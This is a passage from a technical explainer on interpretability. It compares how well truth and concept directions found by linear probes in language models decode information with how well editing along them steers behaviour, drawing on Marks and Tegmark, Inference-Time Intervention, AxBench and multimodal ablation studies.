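The results for language models are less clear-cut. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models represent whether a simple statement is true, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They first copied hidden states between two prompts that differed only in the name of a city, which made the last statement true in one and false in the other. Copying the states over the end of that statement, including its full stop, influenced whether the model went on to label it "TRUE" or "FALSE". They trained probes on these states by several methods, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe trained with log loss. Another method used δ, the average vector of true statements minus that of false ones, which is the direction that mean projection removes.

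They then added each direction to the vectors of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's vector gave the same output from its own probe as the average true statement's vector. An effect of 0 means the model's labels did not change, and 1 means the model labelled the edited statements as confidently as unedited statements with the opposite truth value. The test statements all had the form "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". In each cell, the first number is the effect of adding the direction to false statements, and the second is the effect of subtracting it from true ones.

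| Probe's training statements | 13B: logistic regression | 13B: difference of means | 70B: logistic regression | 70B: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| The same, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Which of two numbers is larger or smaller | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
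| Probable and improbable text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the Spanish statements, so accuracy would not have revealed these differences. The third row is the clearest example. Every probe trained on the comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the logistic regression direction moved the labels only 7 to 13% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter model the two methods are much closer, and logistic regression does better in three of the eight cases.

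The probes in the last row were trained on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but editing along their difference-of-means direction still changed the labels substantially. In the Spanish statements, truth and the probability the model assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so in this test an edit that made a statement look probable could be mistaken for one that made it look true. The probes trained on cities with negations are less exposed to this problem because truth and probability correlate negatively (−0.63) among the negated statements.

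### Why the best separating direction can be the wrong one to push

A state with two entries is enough to show how the two directions diverge. Let z be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let f be some other feature and a be noise, both independent of z and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

h = (z + f + a, f)

Truth lies along the first entry, and the other feature changes both. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). Within each class, the covariance matrix is

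Σ = [2 1; 1 1], with inverse Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

where semicolons separate the rows. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ. Here this is (2, −2), or (1, −1) after rescaling.

The separating direction, (1, −1), decodes better than δ because it uses the second entry to cancel the interference f. The first entry minus the second is z + a, so a probe along (1, −1) is right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for a probe along δ, which reads z + f + a.

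Now suppose we use both directions to turn an average false statement into a true one, scaled as in the experiment:

| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Vector added | Change in first entry | Change in first minus second | Change in second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 76% | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best separating direction | 84% | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The average true statement differs from the average false one by 2, 2 and 0 in the last three columns. Adding the separating direction gives the intended result on its own probe, but a later layer that reads only the first entry receives only half the required change. A layer that reads the second entry receives a change unrelated to truth.

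Adding δ to the vector changes the score of any linear reader v by v·δ, which is the gap between that reader's average scores for true and false statements. Adding the separating direction is guaranteed to have this effect only for the probe that found it and for readers that agree with that probe. For a two-valued property, LEACE, the eraser from an earlier section, uses both directions, measuring along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracting along δ.

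In Marks and Tegmark's comparison, the difference of means, δ, contains whatever else differs on average between the classes, so it would include some of f if f tended to be higher in true statements. Their scaling rule also gives a probe with direction u, of length one, a step of length |u·δ|, which is never more than the length of δ. In the example, the probe's step has length 1.41 and δ has length 2. Part of the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model may therefore come from a larger step rather than a better direction. Repeating the experiment with steps of equal length would separate the two explanations.

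### Shifting a model while it writes

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used truth directions to change what a model writes. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, for every new token, added

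α σ θ

to each of those heads' outputs. Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. For θ they compared the probe's own direction with the difference of means, the same choice that Marks and Tegmark studied.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The shift also produced small gains on three other benchmarks. It made answers less helpful, however, and users have to choose α according to how much helpfulness they will give up. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

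This is weaker evidence about what the model uses than Marks and Tegmark's experiment. They made the model treat particular false statements as true, whereas Li and colleagues apply the same shift at every token of every answer. Greater caution could make the answers more truthful, as could better access to facts. Li and colleagues also report that the probes are 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA's own answers, and take this gap to show how much information the model contains but doesn't output. But the two accuracies come from different tasks. A probe that judges a finished answer is right half the time by guessing, while a model that writes an answer has no such baseline.

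### Reading and steering compared

By 2025 researchers had proposed many ways of finding directions, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and how well it could steer the model to write about that concept. Methods that read the model's internal vectors, including the difference of means, were best at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. In a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on topics from Stack Exchange forums and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

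The two rankings in *AxBench* show that a method can be good at detection without being good at steering. The model may still use the directions that work well for detection, however. A prompt can change many parts of the computation at once, so it may steer better than an edit along one direction, even if the model uses that direction.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that read and intervene at the same place. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) examines three models that take both images and text. Their middle layers encoded answers that the models didn't give, but copying states between runs at those layers, a method called patching, revealed no causal role for this encoding. Only one component had a clear effect, an attention head in one of the models, InternVL3, and it did not carry the encoded answer. The negative result is limited to standard patching, and the paper lists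 one finding that would be reason to reconsider it: a finer method changing at least 15% of the answers at the encoding layer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether training on images affects how a model reasons about text. They subtracted a model's average vector for images from its average vector for text, and removed the resulting direction while the model solved text-only problems. Some problems were spatial, such as working out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, and others, such as evaluating "True and not False", were controls. They measured selectivity as how much more accuracy fell on the spatial problems than on the controls.

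The table compares Chameleon-7B with BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, and therefore two such directions. The probes classified hidden states as coming from either a navigation problem or a logical one. A dash means there is no value.

| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding | BAGEL, generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the whole vector | 100% at every layer | At least 99.9% at every layer | – |
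| Probe on the removed direction alone | 100% at layer 5 | 72.9% at layer 27 | – |
| Extra loss on spatial tasks, in points | 33.2 | −10.9 (not significant) | 16.8 |

Probes were near-perfect at every layer in both Chameleon and BAGEL's understanding route, but removing the direction had a selective effect only in Chameleon. There, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on logic by 5.6. Zhang and colleagues also removed the direction from the first eight layers and compared it with 20 random directions, scaled to remove equally large parts of the vectors. The extra spatial loss was 15.2 points for the real direction and averaged −1.9 for the random ones, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect. The amnesic probing experiments on BERT lacked this stricter kind of control.

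The two kinds of problem use different words, so a probe can tell them apart perfectly by detecting "left" or "True", without any information about space. The researchers therefore also trained probes on navigation problems alone, to predict whether the path ends ahead of the start or behind it. These probes reached 84.2% accuracy in Chameleon and 82.5% in BAGEL's understanding route, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer, so spatial information is readable in both. In most of the other models, though, this property was easiest to read at the embedding layer, before the model had processed the text, which suggests that the probes rely partly on simple cues.

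The result for BAGEL's understanding route doesn't prove that this spatial information is unused. Removing 16 directions instead of one lowered spatial accuracy by 19.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on the controls by 32.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is entangled with information the model needs for everything. The edit to the generation route spared the chosen controls, but at the same strength it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so it did not spare reasoning in general.

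In Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, the direction decoded problem type poorly but had a large effect on task accuracy. At layer 8, it distinguished navigation from logic problems with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing it at that layer lowered accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left accuracy on the control task almost unchanged. Selecting directions by probe accuracy would have missed this one. This is a slightly unfair test of probing, because the coloured-objects task does not depend on the property being predicted, the type of problem.

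The researchers also could not steer the model with this direction. Adding it at layer 8 at various strengths changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task, and in Chameleon no strength they tried improved navigation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the differences between tokens' values along the direction. Removing the direction erases these differences, but adding the same amount to every token leaves them unchanged.
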